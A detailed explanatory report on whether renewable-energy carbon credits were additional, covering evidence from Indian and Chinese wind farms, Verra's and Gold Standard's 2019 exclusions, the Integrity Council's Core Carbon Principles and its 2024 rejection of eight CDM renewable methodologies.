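Additionality is 1 if a project depended on credits and 0 if it did not. Probst and colleagues set it to 0 for Chinese wind power because Chan and Huenteler had found no significant difference in returns. This makes the ratio 0%, however much coal power the turbines displaced. They left out the Indian study because it gives a minimum number of non-additional wind farms, not a best estimate.

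Probst and colleagues estimate that less than 16% of the 972 million credits they covered were real, a shortfall of about 812 million. Chinese wind power was one of the three largest sources of this shortfall, so the 16% figure depends considerably on the estimate that none of its credits were real.

A study may find no statistically significant difference even when one exists, because its estimate is too imprecise to detect it. Suppose a study estimated that credited wind farms had an average return 0.3 percentage points below that of the others, with a margin of error of one point either way. The difference would not be statistically significant, but the true gap could be as large as 1.3 points.

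An average can also make it hard to see that a minority of projects needed credits. If one in five credited wind farms were additional, meaning they would not have gone ahead without credits, and their returns were two percentage points below the rest, the overall average would be only 0.4 points lower than the average for the rest. A researcher might easily miss that difference. Developers also require different returns, so two wind farms with equal returns may not depend equally on credits.

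Still, the result from China is strong evidence against the CDM's test. Developers had claimed that the credited wind farms' returns fell short of what investors required. If most of them had fallen short and the uncredited farms had met the requirement, the two groups' returns should have differed clearly. Instead, they overlapped almost completely. It is reasonable to conclude, as Huenteler and Chan did in 2016, that a large share of the credited wind farms did not need credits. The 0% figure is a working assumption, and the true share of additional wind farms could be much higher.

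### Too many credits per megawatt-hour

Even an additional wind farm can receive too many credits. *Wind Power (Onshore)* (2023), a factsheet from the Carbon Credit Quality Initiative, estimates that the methodologies for large plants (ACM0002, version 20.0) and small plants (AMS-I.D, version 18.0) probably overstate emission reductions by 10% to 30%.

The main reason is that developers may fix the grid emission factor, the tonnes assumed to be saved per megawatt-hour, for a whole crediting period. If the grid becomes cleaner during that period, each megawatt-hour of wind power saves fewer tonnes than the fixed factor. The 50 MW wind farm from the earlier example generates 131,400 MWh a year. With the factor fixed at 0.9, it earns 827,820 credits over seven years. If the true factor starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.05 a year, it averages 0.75, and the wind farm saves 689,850 tonnes. The developer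 then receives 20% too many credits, even if it reported every figure in its application honestly. This error does not occur if the grid's true emission factor stays the same.

This estimate is separate from additionality, which the Carbon Credit Quality Initiative scores at 1 to 3.2 out of 5 for onshore wind, depending partly on how strictly a program requires proof that developers considered credits before investing. The two problems compound each other. In India, at most 48 of every 100 credits went to wind farms that Calel and colleagues did not flag. If all of those farms were additional but received 10% to 30% too many credits, only about 37 to 44 of the 100 would represent a real tonne. This is only an illustration, because many of the Indian wind farms used earlier versions of the methodologies and the error varies between grids.

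### Effects on the wider economy

All these calculations assume that a megawatt-hour of wind power replaces a megawatt-hour from other plants. But more wind power can make electricity cheaper, and people may then use more of it. If credits lead to an extra 100 MWh of wind power, and the lower prices raise consumption by 20 MWh, other plants generate only 80 MWh less. If those plants emit 0.9 tonnes per MWh, a program would count 90 tonnes saved when emissions had fallen by 72.

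Globus-Harris and Karney (2026), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets*, use a mathematical model of a whole economy to compare the reductions that conventional accounting attributes to additional projects with the change in total emissions. For many plausible parameter values, conventional accounting overstates the reductions even if every project depended on credits. In extreme cases, total emissions rise. This can happen when energy companies find it hard to replace fossil fuels with renewables but other businesses can easily switch to using more energy, because renewable and fossil energy then tend to grow together.

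That extreme outcome seems less likely for wind farms on a large grid, where a megawatt-hour from wind can usually replace one from coal, than where clean and dirty inputs are harder to interchange. Globus-Harris and Karney chose their numbers to illustrate the US economy, not to estimate what happened in India or China. Their model also assumes that the government buys the credits with tax revenue, so it leaves out the extra emissions from companies that use credits instead of cutting their own emissions.

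In the model, conventional accounting can also underestimate the effect of credits. A wind farm that would have been built without credits still earns more from each extra megawatt-hour when credits are valuable, so its owner may repair the turbines faster and lose less output. Accounting that treats the whole wind farm as non-additional leaves out this gain.

But this gain does not justify the credits such wind farms received. If credits led the owner of the 50 MW wind farm to generate 2% more power, emissions would fall by about 2,400 tonnes a year. The CDM would have issued the wind farm more than 118,000 credits, because it credited all the output, not just the extra 2%.

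Newer evidence from China concerns factories that sold credits for projects such as recovering waste heat. Chen, Ryan and Xu (2025), in *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets*, found that these companies' emissions rose by 49% after they began a CDM project. According to *Paying to pollute* (2025), VoxDev's summary of the research, the companies had forecast a 20% fall, and emissions at companies whose applications failed rose by 25%. Both increases are relative to similar companies that did not take part.

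Chen and colleagues attribute 35 percentage points of the 49% rise to selection, since fast-growing companies were more likely to apply to the CDM and win approval. They attribute the other 14 points to the projects themselves, which made production more efficient and so encouraged the companies to expand. A wind farm is different because it burns no fuel and can expand without emitting more. But the selection of fast-growing companies resembles what happened in India, where the selection process also favoured stronger candidates.

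### Solar, hydro, poorer countries and voluntary credits

Calel and colleagues extend their Indian result to every type of CDM project in the world and estimate 6.1 billion tonnes of extra emissions. This is the least reliable number in their study, because a rate measured on Indian wind farms is weak evidence for other types of project. Probst and colleagues estimate that about 68% of the credits for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas from refrigerant factories, represented real emissions cuts, compared with 11% for efficient cookstoves.

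The findings are more relevant to other large renewable plants, which also earn most of their revenue from electricity. Probst and colleagues searched for studies of solar and hydro projects too, but most of the quantitative evidence they found on renewable energy was about grid-connected wind farms, so the evidence for solar power is indirect. Credits that added little to a wind farm's revenue would also have added little to a solar plant's, but a plant with higher costs might have been less likely to go ahead without help.

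Large dams had been built without credits for longer than wind farms had, so there is even more reason to doubt that they needed credits. This would be harder to test with the Indian method. Calel and colleagues could rank wind farms by three features because wind farms are relatively simple, but the cost of a dam also depends on the valley, the rock and the people who have to move.

It is least clear whether these findings apply to poorer countries. Calel and colleagues chose India because earlier assessments had expected the CDM to work well there, and they regard their result as close to the best the program could achieve. But Indian wind farms also had guaranteed electricity prices and generous tax relief, and many received a bonus for every unit they generated. In a country without this support and with more expensive loans, fewer wind farms would be built without credits, so credits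 could be decisive more often. The credits could also be too small to matter, in which case the wind farms would not be built and nobody would receive credits for them. No one has yet done a comparable study in such countries.

This evidence also applies to the voluntary market, because most of the wind credits on sale in 2023 came from projects that had registered with the CDM between 2010 and 2013, according to the Carbon Credit Quality Initiative. Some of these projects had since moved to Verra's program, but the move did not change why developers had built them. The evidence applies less directly to projects that never passed through the CDM, because they come from other years and countries, although their developers used the same methodologies. CDM credits sold for about $10 or more during much of India's wind boom. A developer expecting only a few dollars per credit on the voluntary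 market would have had even less reason to make building depend on credit revenue.

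## Falling costs and the first exclusions in 2019

Developers finished the Indian and Chinese wind farms in these studies by 2013, when turbines and solar panels were still expensive. Both then became much cheaper, so more developers could build without carbon credits, but the additionality tests stayed much the same.

Energy analysts usually track these costs through the levelized cost of electricity. This is the constant price per megawatt-hour that would just cover everything a plant's owner pays over its lifetime, including the return that lenders and investors require. For a plant with the same output every year:

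levelized cost = (yearly payment to lenders and investors + yearly running costs) ÷ yearly output in MWh

The table gives global averages for newly completed plants, in 2025 dollars per MWh. The figures come from *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2025*, a report by Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA).

| | 2010 | 2015 | 2018 | 2025 | Change since 2010 |
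|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large solar plants | 408 | 134 | 79 | 44 | −89% |
| Onshore wind | 114 | 76 | 56 | 33 | −71% |

Solar's cost fell mostly because construction costs dropped from $5,399 to $667 per kilowatt. Dardour and colleagues estimate that each doubling of the world's installed capacity cut construction costs by about 34% for solar and 25% for onshore wind. Hydropower's levelized cost, by contrast, rose by 41%, to $62, though in 2010 it had been far cheaper than wind or solar.

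China lowers these averages because it builds most of the world's new wind and solar plants and builds them cheaply. Without China, the 2025 figures are $55 for solar and $51 for onshore wind.

### The same wind farm for $50 million

The 50 MW wind farm in the earlier example cost $60 million and returned about 8.6% without credits, below the 10% benchmark. If it cost $50 million to build and nothing else changed, it would still earn $6.384 million a year after running costs, and its return without credits would rise to about 11.3%. The wind farm would then no longer be additional, although its effect on the grid would be the same. Its return would reach the benchmark at a building cost of about $54.4 million, only 9% below the original cost.

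Levelized cost gives the same result. If investors require a 10% return, the lower building cost reduces the wind farm's levelized cost from $65 to $56 per MWh. The wind farm sells power at $60 per MWh, and credits at $10 each add $9 per MWh. The developer needed credit revenue to break even at the old building cost but no longer does.

The example assumes a fixed power price, but a government might change it. If it cut the price to $55 as wind power became cheaper, the return without credits would drop to about 9.6% and the wind farm would pass the test again. The result depends on the gap between cost and price, and a global cost figure covers only the cost.

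### Cheap to build, hard to finance

According to Dardour and colleagues, more than 90% of the large renewable plants completed in 2025 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in the same market. But that figure covers only completed plants, so it excludes projects that could not get financing.

Wind and solar plants incur nearly all their costs at the start, so they depend heavily on the cost of capital, the average return that a project's lenders and investors require. Dardour and colleagues estimate that this return, after inflation, is around 3% for plants with secure contracts in the United States and Australia, and above 10% in the riskiest economies. In their model, national conditions such as inflation, interest rates and government credit risk explain 56% of the variation in financing costs, and the choice of technology explains 24%.

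The next table applies this to the example. The wind farm sells power at $60 per MWh, or earns $69 with credits at $10.

| Cost of capital | Levelized cost if it costs $60 million | Levelized cost if it costs $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $42: built without credits | $37: built without credits |
| 10% | $65: built only with credits | $56: built without credits |
| 12% | $73: not built even with credits | $62: built only with credits |

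Cheaper turbines therefore make credits unnecessary in countries where capital costs 10%, but where it costs 12%, they lower the wind farm's costs enough for credits to make it profitable, provided the credit price is high enough. At $2 per credit, a typical price for renewable energy in 2024, the wind farm in the bottom row would earn $61.80 per MWh against a cost of $62.36, so nobody would build it.

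Projects with equal levelized costs can also have very different finances. Power Technology, using IRENA's figures, reported that onshore wind power cost about $52 per MWh in both Europe and Africa in 2024, but that the split between equipment and financing costs differed considerably.

The cost of capital depends partly on who buys the electricity, because lenders want a long contract with a buyer they trust to pay. Dardour and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of capital is roughly twice as high for plants that sell at market prices as for plants with long-term contracts. A contract with a state utility that pays late, or may not pay at all, reassures lenders much less. *Renewable-Energy Carbon Credits Losing Steam* (2024), an analysis by the financial data company MSCI, lists such buyers among the obstacles in some markets, along with missing grid infrastructure, red tape and political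 risk.

A weak grid reduces the amount of electricity an owner can sell. If the grid could not take a tenth of the $50 million wind farm's electricity, the farm's return would fall from 11.3% to about 9.3%, below the benchmark again. IRENA warned of grid and financing problems in emerging markets in its announcement of low costs, *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025).

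Crediting programs thus had good reason to stop supporting wind and solar in some countries but not in others, though it was difficult to decide which countries to exclude.

### Verra's exclusions

In May 2018, Verra proposed closing its main program, the Verified Carbon Standard (VCS), to several types of new project. It had reviewed the literature on how their costs compared with those of dirtier alternatives, how much credits added to their finances, how common they were and how much support governments gave them. Verra's *Revision to Scope of VCS Program* (2018) concluded that some project types had "moved beyond their need to be supported by carbon financing". It also said that renewables had accounted for more of the previous decade's growth in generating capacity than other kinds of power.

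Verra published the final rule on 19 September 2019 in its *VCS Standard* (2019). It excluded new wind, solar and geothermal plants of any size that feed a national or regional grid, unless they were in a Least Developed Country, a United Nations category that did not include India, China or Vietnam. Verra excluded hydro plants above 15 MW everywhere and accepted smaller ones only in Least Developed Countries. The rule also covered some projects outside renewable electricity, such as waste heat recovery.

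Verra's consultation papers give no separate reason for treating large dams more strictly. Falling costs cannot explain it, since hydropower was getting more expensive, but the case for crediting dams had always been weaker.

Of the 35 organisations and individuals who commented on the first proposal, about half opposed it. Some argued that excluded projects brought other benefits, such as local development. In *Revision to Scope of VCS Program* (2019), Verra agreed that they could, but replied that such benefits do not make a project additional and that developers could certify them separately. Other critics pointed to poor regions within richer countries. Verra had looked for a way to identify such regions but decided to keep to a fixed list of countries. It also dropped a proposed exemption for small island states because that category was based on geography, not income.

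The most important objection was that Verra should write a stricter additionality test instead of banning whole classes of project. Verra replied that more elaborate criteria would be cumbersome and less clear, but acknowledged in its *Public Consultation Summary of Comments* that the rule would shut out "certain truly additional projects". After the second consultation, it made one concession, for plants serving micro-grids in places without reliable electricity.

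This was a reasonable decision, given the record of the existing tests and the falling number of applicants that needed credits. But a list of countries is a crude substitute for the cost of capital. A wind farm in the bottom row of the table above would lose access to credits if its country was poor and risky but not among the very poorest. The rule also did not improve the test for projects in the Least Developed Countries.

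In June 2025, Verra proposed loosening the restriction by changing its list of excluded activities (*Public Consultation on Version 5 of the Verified Carbon Standard Program*, 2025). ESG Post's *Verra opens final consultation on major revisions to Verified Carbon Standard* (2025) reported that the changes would admit more grid-connected renewable projects, particularly in low- to middle-income countries.

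### Gold Standard's exclusions

Gold Standard reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. According to its *Renewable Energy Eligibility Criteria* (2018), renewable energy was becoming an attractive business that could raise its own funding in many middle- and high-income countries. Gold Standard wanted carbon finance to go where barriers remained. After a second consultation, described in its *Renewable energy eligibility* (2019), it published its rule in October 2019 and applied it to projects submitted after 24 January 2020.

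Gold Standard's *Renewable Energy Activity Requirements* (2019) made a new grid-connected plant ineligible if the country was upper-middle- or high-income, or if the plant's technology already made up more than 5% of the grid's capacity. Least Developed Countries, small island developing states and landlocked developing countries were exempt from both conditions. The table compares the two programs' rules at the start of 2020, omitting case-by-case exceptions.

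| Proposed plant | Verra | Gold Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MW wind farm in a Least Developed Country | Eligible | Eligible |
| 50 MW hydro plant in a Least Developed Country | Excluded | Eligible if it meets extra hydro rules |
| Wind farm in a small island state that is not a Least Developed Country | Excluded | Eligible |
| Wind farm in a lower-middle-income country with 3% wind | Excluded | Eligible |
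| Wind farm in a lower-middle-income country with 8% wind | Excluded | Excluded unless the country is an island state or landlocked |
| Wind farm in an upper-middle-income country | Excluded | Excluded unless the country is an island state or landlocked |

An eligible plant still had to pass an additionality test. The developer of an ineligible plant could ask Gold Standard for an exception if the plant was in a conflict zone, sold power cheaply to poor customers, or used a technology that was uncommon in its part of the country. The developer had to support the request with an investment analysis. The exceptions let Gold Standard help the poor regions that Verra had given up trying to define, but they also brought back the kind of calculation that developers could adjust in their own favour.

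By August 2021, Gold Standard had changed which projects it excluded. Its *Renewable Energy Activity Requirements* (2021) exempted offshore wind and plants that generate electricity from landfill gas or biogas, temporarily admitted small scattered installations of up to 500 kilowatts each, and withdrew the exemption from high-income island and landlocked states.

### Plants that were already registered

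Both programs applied their exclusions only to new projects. Verra's *VCS Version 4* (2019) allowed any plant whose developer had requested registration by 31 December 2019 to keep earning credits for its whole crediting period, the time during which a program issues credits to it. Verra had announced its plan in May 2018, so developers had about 19 months to apply. In March 2020 Verra also stopped developers from moving excluded plants into the VCS from other programs, except for transfers already under contract.

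Under the older rules, a wind farm received credits for ten years and could renew twice, for a total of 30 years. Verra's *Update to Project Crediting Period Requirements* (2018) acknowledged that such projects did not seem to need 30 years of carbon finance. Verra limited new projects to either three periods totaling 21 years or a single ten-year period. Projects already registered kept the old terms.

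At each renewal, the developer had to show that the law still did not require the project and that the baseline scenario still applied. Verra did not mention a new investment analysis. If the 50 MW wind farm had opened at the start of 2015 and run for 20 years, it could have earned about 1.8 million more credits from 2020, assuming the grid emission factor stayed at 0.9.

Gold Standard limited renewable projects to 15 years of credits, with a renewal every five years, and required developers to show a continuing financial need. But developers could register a program of plants and add more over time. Gold Standard's *Eligibility Requirements for Renewable Energy PoAs* (2020) let registered programs keep adding plants under the old rules until their next renewal, and those plants could earn credits for their full term.

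The exclusions kept out new applicants but did not reopen earlier approvals. There is a principled case for leaving alone the old plants that needed credits to be built, since a fall in turbine prices in 2018 cannot change an investment decision made in 2010. But the studies of India and China give strong reason to doubt that many old plants needed them.

Old plants therefore kept adding to the supply. By August 2024, according to MSCI, about 1,700 renewable projects had issued more than 750 million voluntary credits since 2010, and 350 million were still available to buy. Changemakr's *Renewable-energy carbon credits rejected by high-integrity scheme* cites a lower count of just over 280 million from the campaign group Carbon Market Watch. Both counts exceed the Integrity Council's figure of 236 million, which covers only the eight rejected methodologies.

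The stock built up even though companies were using these credits. MSCI found that renewable projects accounted for 30% of all voluntary credits issued but 36% of those companies had retired. Shell and Total were among the biggest buyers in the year before the Council's decision. In 2023 the carmaker Audi used nearly 100,000 credits from an Indian solar project to call its handover of electric cars carbon-neutral, Changemakr reported. The project had generated them in 2021, when Verra no longer accepted new grid-connected solar plants in India.

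Low prices did little to slow the supply. In the first half of 2024, renewable energy credits sold for an average of $1.80 to $2.80, less than any other type, and MSCI calculated that credits made up under 4% of the projects' revenue. But once a wind farm is running, its owner pays only for audits and fees to get credits. At $2 per credit, the 50 MW wind farm would earn about $237,000 a year from them.

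Developers of new plants could also apply to other crediting programs. When MSCI published its analysis, nearly 1,000 renewable projects were waiting to join the Global Carbon Council, a newer program, though it was unclear how many it would accept.

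## The Core Carbon Principles of 2023 and their additionality test

The exclusions of 2019 left each crediting program with its own rules, so buyers still had no common standard for comparing credits.

In September 2020 Mark Carney, a UN special envoy for climate action, formed the Taskforce on Scaling Voluntary Carbon Markets to enlarge the market and raise confidence in its credits. The Institute of International Finance, an association of banks and other financial companies, sponsored it, and more than 250 institutions joined. In January 2021 the Taskforce proposed common principles for credit quality and a new body to apply them. That body, which became the Integrity Council, started in September 2021. Some critics feared that companies with a stake in the market would shape its rules.

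The Council's Governing Board makes the final decisions. Its chair, Annette Nazareth, had been the Taskforce's operating lead. The Board has 22 seats, three of them for Indigenous Peoples and local communities, according to the ICVCM's *Integrity Council launches global benchmark for high-integrity carbon credits*. A secretariat handles the daily work, and an Expert Panel gives technical advice.

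Programs choose whether to apply for the label and can keep any methodology out of the assessment. Verra withheld its older methodologies for protecting forests, which covered 27% of the credits on the market, according to the ICVCM's *Integrity Council reaches new milestone, assessing 100 carbon credit methodologies*. Still, programs with 98% of the market had applied by early 2024. A program without the label risked more than its reputation, because the British government had said it intended to endorse the principles and the US derivatives regulator had drafted guidance consistent with them.

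### The ten principles

In March 2023 the Council issued the ten Core Carbon Principles and the criteria for crediting programs. On 27 July it added the criteria for types of credit, including the additionality test, and opened the full Assessment Framework to applications. It reissued the documents in 2024, and the details below come from the 2024 versions.

| Area | Principles |
|---|---|
| Governance | Effective governance; tracking; transparency; independent auditing |
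| Emissions impact | Additionality; permanence; robust quantification; no double counting |
| Sustainable development | Benefits and safeguards; contribution to the net-zero transition |

A project must meet every principle, so a wind farm that lacks additionality does not qualify, even if it brings jobs to a poor district.

The additionality principle uses the usual definition, but a footnote adds that methods other than investment analysis can give strong assurance of additionality for some types of project. That is sensible for a project such as burning off methane from an abandoned mine.

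The Council checks whether a program's rules, including its methodologies, would make developers prove additionality properly, rather than testing individual projects itself. The criteria in the ICVCM's *Assessment Framework* (2024) are therefore requirements for programs, which must impose them on developers.

### Existing laws and early plans

A program may register a project only if the project's emission reductions go beyond what enforced laws require, a condition known as regulatory surplus. The criteria treat every law in high-income countries as enforced. In other countries, a law counts as enforced unless authoritative, up-to-date information shows otherwise.

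Suppose a rich country and a poorer one both require landfill operators to capture half of their methane. In the rich country, an operator can earn credits only for what it captures beyond that half. In the poorer country, an operator could earn credits for all the methane it captures, but only with good evidence that the authorities do not enforce the law. The developer or the program must check the law before registration and again at suitable intervals, such as each renewal of the crediting period.

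This condition does little to exclude wind farms where governments subsidize them instead of ordering companies to build them. The subsidies matter in the investment analysis, where they count as revenue.

The next criterion is whether the developer had credits in mind from the beginning. A program can require the developer to submit public evidence of this from before the project started, and to do so within a year of the start. Or it can set a reasonable limit, such as two or three years, on the time between the start and the first audit or the application for registration. With only a time limit, a developer that first heard of credits a year after starting could still qualify. The ICVCM has said that it may remove the time-limit option from the next version.

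### Three ways to show additionality

A project that meets these conditions must then take one of three routes.

| Route | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| Investment analysis and common practice analysis | Credits make the project financially attractive, and similar projects are not already widespread |
| Barrier analysis and common practice analysis | Credits overcome a specific obstacle, and similar projects are not already widespread |
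| Standardised approach | The project meets criteria that the program has set in advance for a whole class of projects |

A program can also propose a method of its own, if it publishes an explanation of why the method is equally strict.

The first two routes closely resemble the additionality tool of the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), but the investment analysis has stricter conditions. The developer's assumptions must match the information it gave its managers, investors and lenders. This rules out preparing one analysis for the program and another for the bank, as some CDM developers admitted doing. A developer that used a power price of $60 in its application and $66 in its loan papers would break the rule, though an auditor would need to see the loan papers to notice.

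The benchmark must be in line with the usual cost of capital for that type of project in that country and sector. Chinese wind developers would find it hard to defend their 8% benchmark under this rule, and Indian developers would need outside evidence to support the returns their own companies require.

The analysis must cover the plant's expected operating life, or at least ten years if it includes the plant's value at the end of that period. Otherwise a developer could make a good investment look bad by leaving out the later years. The 50 MW wind farm from the earlier example returns 8.6% over 20 years without credits. If its developer counted only ten years and gave the turbines no value after that, the return would drop to about 1%.

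The largest change from the CDM is a stricter standard for passing. After 2007, a CDM project only had to show that its return without credits was below the benchmark. Under the Council's criteria, credits must also improve the project's finances "decisively" and be able to lift the return to at least the benchmark. The table applies both tests to the same wind farm, which costs $60 million to build, using a benchmark of 10%.

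| Credit price the developer expects | Return with credits | CDM test after 2007 | Integrity Council's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 11.1% | Passes | Passes, if 2.5 points is a decisive increase |
| $5 | 9.8% | Passes | Fails |
| $2 | 9.1% | Passes | Fails |

The wind farm needs about $5.60 per credit to reach 10%. If the developer expects a lower price and builds anyway, credits are not why it built. The new condition therefore excludes projects that the CDM test let through without good reason.

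It also gives developers a reason to forecast high credit prices. The criteria require evidence for such assumptions but do not set a price. They also do not specify how large an increase is decisive. Developers must test the result against "reasonable variation" in their assumptions, but the criteria do not quantify this range. Nor do they require developers to change two inputs at once, although doing so was enough to reverse the result in the earlier example.

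Developers can instead compare the project with alternatives that provide the same product or service. The project passes if it would not be the most profitable option without credits. This test is weaker than the benchmark test because it does not explicitly require credits to make up the difference in profitability. If a coal plant returned 13% and a wind farm 9%, the wind farm could pass even if credits raised its return to only 9.5%.

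### Barriers, common practice and standardised approaches

For barrier analysis, the Council accepts financial, institutional and information barriers. It accepts others only if the methodology or another program document describes them explicitly. The developer must give verifiable evidence that each barrier exists and that credit revenue is decisive in overcoming it. As under the CDM, at least one alternative must be free of significant barriers.

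For example, a developer that argues banks will not finance wind power must show that loans are unavailable for that type of project in that country, that income from carbon credits would change this, and that some alternative could go ahead without the same difficulty. If the size of a barrier is uncertain, the developer must interpret the evidence so that the chance of overstating the barrier is no more than 10%.

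Both investment and barrier analysis also require a common practice analysis. The program must compare recent uptake, or the number of existing installations, with a realistic maximum for the market. If a region has 300 MW of wind power, that is 3% of the maximum if the program uses the grid's full 10,000 MW capacity, but 30% if it uses the 1,000 MW of wind power that could realistically be built there. The program must also choose the geographical area and the threshold above which projects fail. The Council requires both to be "appropriate" but gives no figures, so programs have more freedom here than anywhere else in the test.

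With a standardised approach, the program does most of the additionality assessment itself. It might list technologies that qualify automatically, as the CDM did, and the auditor would only check whether a project fits the list. The program must publish its data and reasoning and have experts review them, and the approach must be about as strict as the other routes. The program must also review the analysis regularly, for example every three years, to reflect changes such as falling costs. Even a three-year interval may be too long for some technologies, since the average cost of power from large new solar plants fell by 41% between 2015 and 2018.

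When a program tightens a standardised approach, it does not have to apply the change to projects it has already registered. The Council also does not require a new additionality test when a crediting period ends, though it may add one for some types of credit. At renewal, programs must reassess the baseline scenario, including whether the original conditions and barriers still exist. The effect of this reassessment depends on whether a program stops issuing credits when a barrier has disappeared.

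The criteria set no limit on the share of non-additional projects that a methodology may let through, although for counting tonnes the Council wants at least a 66% likelihood that a methodology does not overestimate reductions. An earlier draft asked experts to estimate the probability that a type of project was additional. In comments that the ICVCM collected, one anonymous reviewer objected that percentages based on expert judgment were artificial because they only expressed a subjective opinion. The objection is fair, but the final version checks whether a methodology has the right rules, which does not show how many non-additional projects qualify despite those rules.

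### The two approvals

The Council approves the program and the methodology separately, which it calls a "two-tick" process. The first tick, for the program, covers matters such as governance, the registry and supervision of auditors. Programs that already qualified for CORSIA, the UN aviation agency's offsetting scheme for airlines, did not have to prove again that they met CORSIA's requirements in these areas, but they did have to meet some that the Council added. By August 2024, Verra, Gold Standard, ACR and the Climate Action Reserve all had the first tick.

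For the second tick, the Council first sorted more than 100 methodologies into categories of similar projects. It had 36 categories when assessments began and 29 by August 2024. A group of internal and external experts then placed each category on one of three tracks, described in the ICVCM's *Core Carbon Principles assessments and Working Groups now underway* (2023):

- Internal assessment by the secretariat and members of the Expert Panel. These categories, such as landfill methane, covered 8% of credits.
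- Assessment by a working group with outside specialists, for complex cases. These categories covered 47% of credits and included renewable energy.
- Assessment after all the others, for categories unlikely to qualify. These covered 1% of credits and included waste heat recovery.

A working group can have up to 12 outside experts on methodologies, who may come from campaign groups, rating companies, project developers or the crediting programs themselves, according to the ICVCM's *How We Assess Carbon-Crediting Methodologies*. It can also have up to two members of Indigenous Peoples or local communities and up to five people from the Council's own committees and experts. People who develop methodologies know their weaknesses, but some also have an interest in the result, so the Governing Board makes the final decision rather than the working group. Before that, the program responds to a draft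 report and the Council's Standards Oversight Committee makes a recommendation. If the Board is likely to reject a methodology or demand changes, the program can ask for a hearing first.

The working groups also consider published research. The ICVCM's *Core Carbon Principles, Assessment Framework and Assessment Procedure* (2024) allows the Board to approve a category whose written rules fall short on additionality if other evidence, such as academic studies, shows that its projects are additional. This could help a type of project that depends wholly on credits but has a badly written methodology. It would help wind power much less, given what researchers found in India and China.

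The formal procedure has three outcomes: approval, approval once the program has made specified changes, and rejection. In practice, the Board also approves some methodologies with conditions attached. Ethical Marketing News, reproducing a Council announcement from 2026, lists conditional approvals separately from remedial actions. The difference matters to buyers:

| Outcome | Effect on the label | Example |
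|---|---|---|
| Approval | Credits can carry it | A methodology for restoring mangroves |
| Conditional approval | Only credits that meet the conditions can carry it | A landfill methodology, with a limit of 10 MW on projects that generate electricity |
| Remedial action | No credits in the category can carry it until the Board accepts the changes | Credits for carbon removal under a regional forest program |
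| Rejection | Credits cannot carry it | A methodology for replacing a potent greenhouse gas in magnesium production |

The ICVCM explained in August 2024 that a project combining several methodologies loses the label if the Board has rejected any one of them. Eco-Business' *ICVCM approves another carbon credit standard, mangrove restoration rules as high integrity* reported that the Council had approved nine programs and 40 methodologies by 2026.

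The Council publishes its decisions with reasons but keeps the deliberations and assessment reports confidential. The ICVCM's *How we assess* says this lets experts speak openly without fear of repercussions. As a result, however, outsiders cannot check how the Board interpreted words such as "decisively" or "appropriate", the parts of the test most open to argument.

### Too weak, too vague or too demanding

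The draft framework drew objections from opposite directions. During the public consultation in 2022, Verra supported the project but raised "conceptual concerns" and objected to how extensive the assessment procedures were. Barbara Haya, a researcher on carbon offsets, argued in a comment on the same draft that programs had issued too many credits even though they already used principles such as additionality. Haya said new principles would help only if the Council examined each type of credit rigorously and had the resources to do it.

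When the full framework appeared in July 2023, the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth made a similar complaint. Its article *ICVCM’s assessment framework fails to put robust checks* argued that the additionality requirements were the same as those programs already had, and that developers would keep gaming them by following the letter of the rules. It also criticised the Council for not addressing auditors' conflicts of interest. Carbon Market Watch's *Integrity Council’s rulebook sets minimum threshold instead of high bar* (2023) focused on forests, for which the Council required only 40 years of monitoring, while Verra measured the risk of losing the stored carbon over 100 years.

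Others criticized the standard's wording more than the standard itself. Carbon Pulse's *Voluntary carbon market braces for ‘ICVCM impact’ after framework release* (2023) reported that some market experts saw too much "wriggle room and ambiguity", though it also expected a good number of projects to miss the label. MSCI's *ICVCM’s Core Carbon Principles Narrow the Gap Between Idealism and Pragmatism* (2023) considered the additionality standard high but warned that its interpretation might vary.

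The Council argued that it had set a minimum standard that programs could meet and would raise it over time. It planned to revise the rules every two to three years and published a list of changes it was considering, including longer monitoring for forests. The ICVCM's *Assessment Framework* page describes the procedure the Council has since set up for issuing interpretations and clarifications. These measures answer the charge of vagueness better than that of weakness, since a promise to tighten the rules later does not improve the credits that carry the label now. Under the Council's procedure, a labelled credit keeps its label until someone retires or cancels it.

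A wind farm expecting $2 per credit could pass the CDM's test and fail the Council's, so Down To Earth was wrong to say that nothing had changed. Its concern about gaming was justified, though, because CDM developers had found ways around similar rules. A methodology can contain every provision the Council asks for and still admit projects that are not additional if auditors accept weak evidence. The Council can make spot checks and suspend a program after serious violations, but it relies on the programs and their auditors to examine each project.

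## The decision of July 2024 and its reasons

Renewable energy was the first large part of the market to face the Council's additionality test. In June 2024 the Council had approved seven methodologies for capturing landfill methane and destroying ozone-depleting substances, but these covered only about eight million unretired credits. The renewable energy methodologies it ruled on next covered nearly thirty times as many.

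One of the Council's six expert working groups assessed the renewable energy methodologies, according to the ICVCM's *Assessment Status*. The Governing Board made its decision on 30 July 2024, and the Council announced it on 6 August. By April 2026, the Council treated Board members who work in the carbon market as having a conflict of interest in every assessment and did not let them vote, according to a meeting report from the ICVCM (2026).

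### The eight methodologies

All eight came from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), and the Board rejected each of them for both Verra and Gold Standard.

| Methodology | Versions rejected | What it credits | Council's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM0002 | 1.0 to 21.0 | Large renewable plants that feed a grid | Grid-connected |
| AMS-I.D | 1.0 to 18.0 | Small renewable plants that feed a grid | Grid-connected |
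| ACM0006 | 1.0 to 16.0 | Electricity and heat from biomass | Grid-connected |
| ACM0018 | 1.0 to 6.0 | Electricity from biomass in power-only plants | Grid-connected |
| AM0036 | 1.0 to 7.0 | Heat from biomass | Thermal |
| AM0072 | 1.0 to 3.0 | Geothermal heating of buildings | Thermal |
| AMS-I.L | 1.0 to 4.0 | Electricity for rural communities | Mini-grids |
| AMS-I.A | 1.0 to 19.0 | Electricity that users generate themselves | Off-grid |

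The list covers more than wind and solar farms. AMS-I.L served villages with their own small grids, and AMS-I.A served users with no grid connection. The Council's announcement grouped the two heating methodologies under grid-connected energy, but its status table lists them separately.

Using data from January 2024, the ICVCM estimated that the rejected methodologies covered 236 million unretired credits, or 32% of the market. Its approvals to date, including those announced the same day as the rejection, covered about 27 million credits, or 3.6%, so it had refused the label to almost nine credits for every one it had approved.

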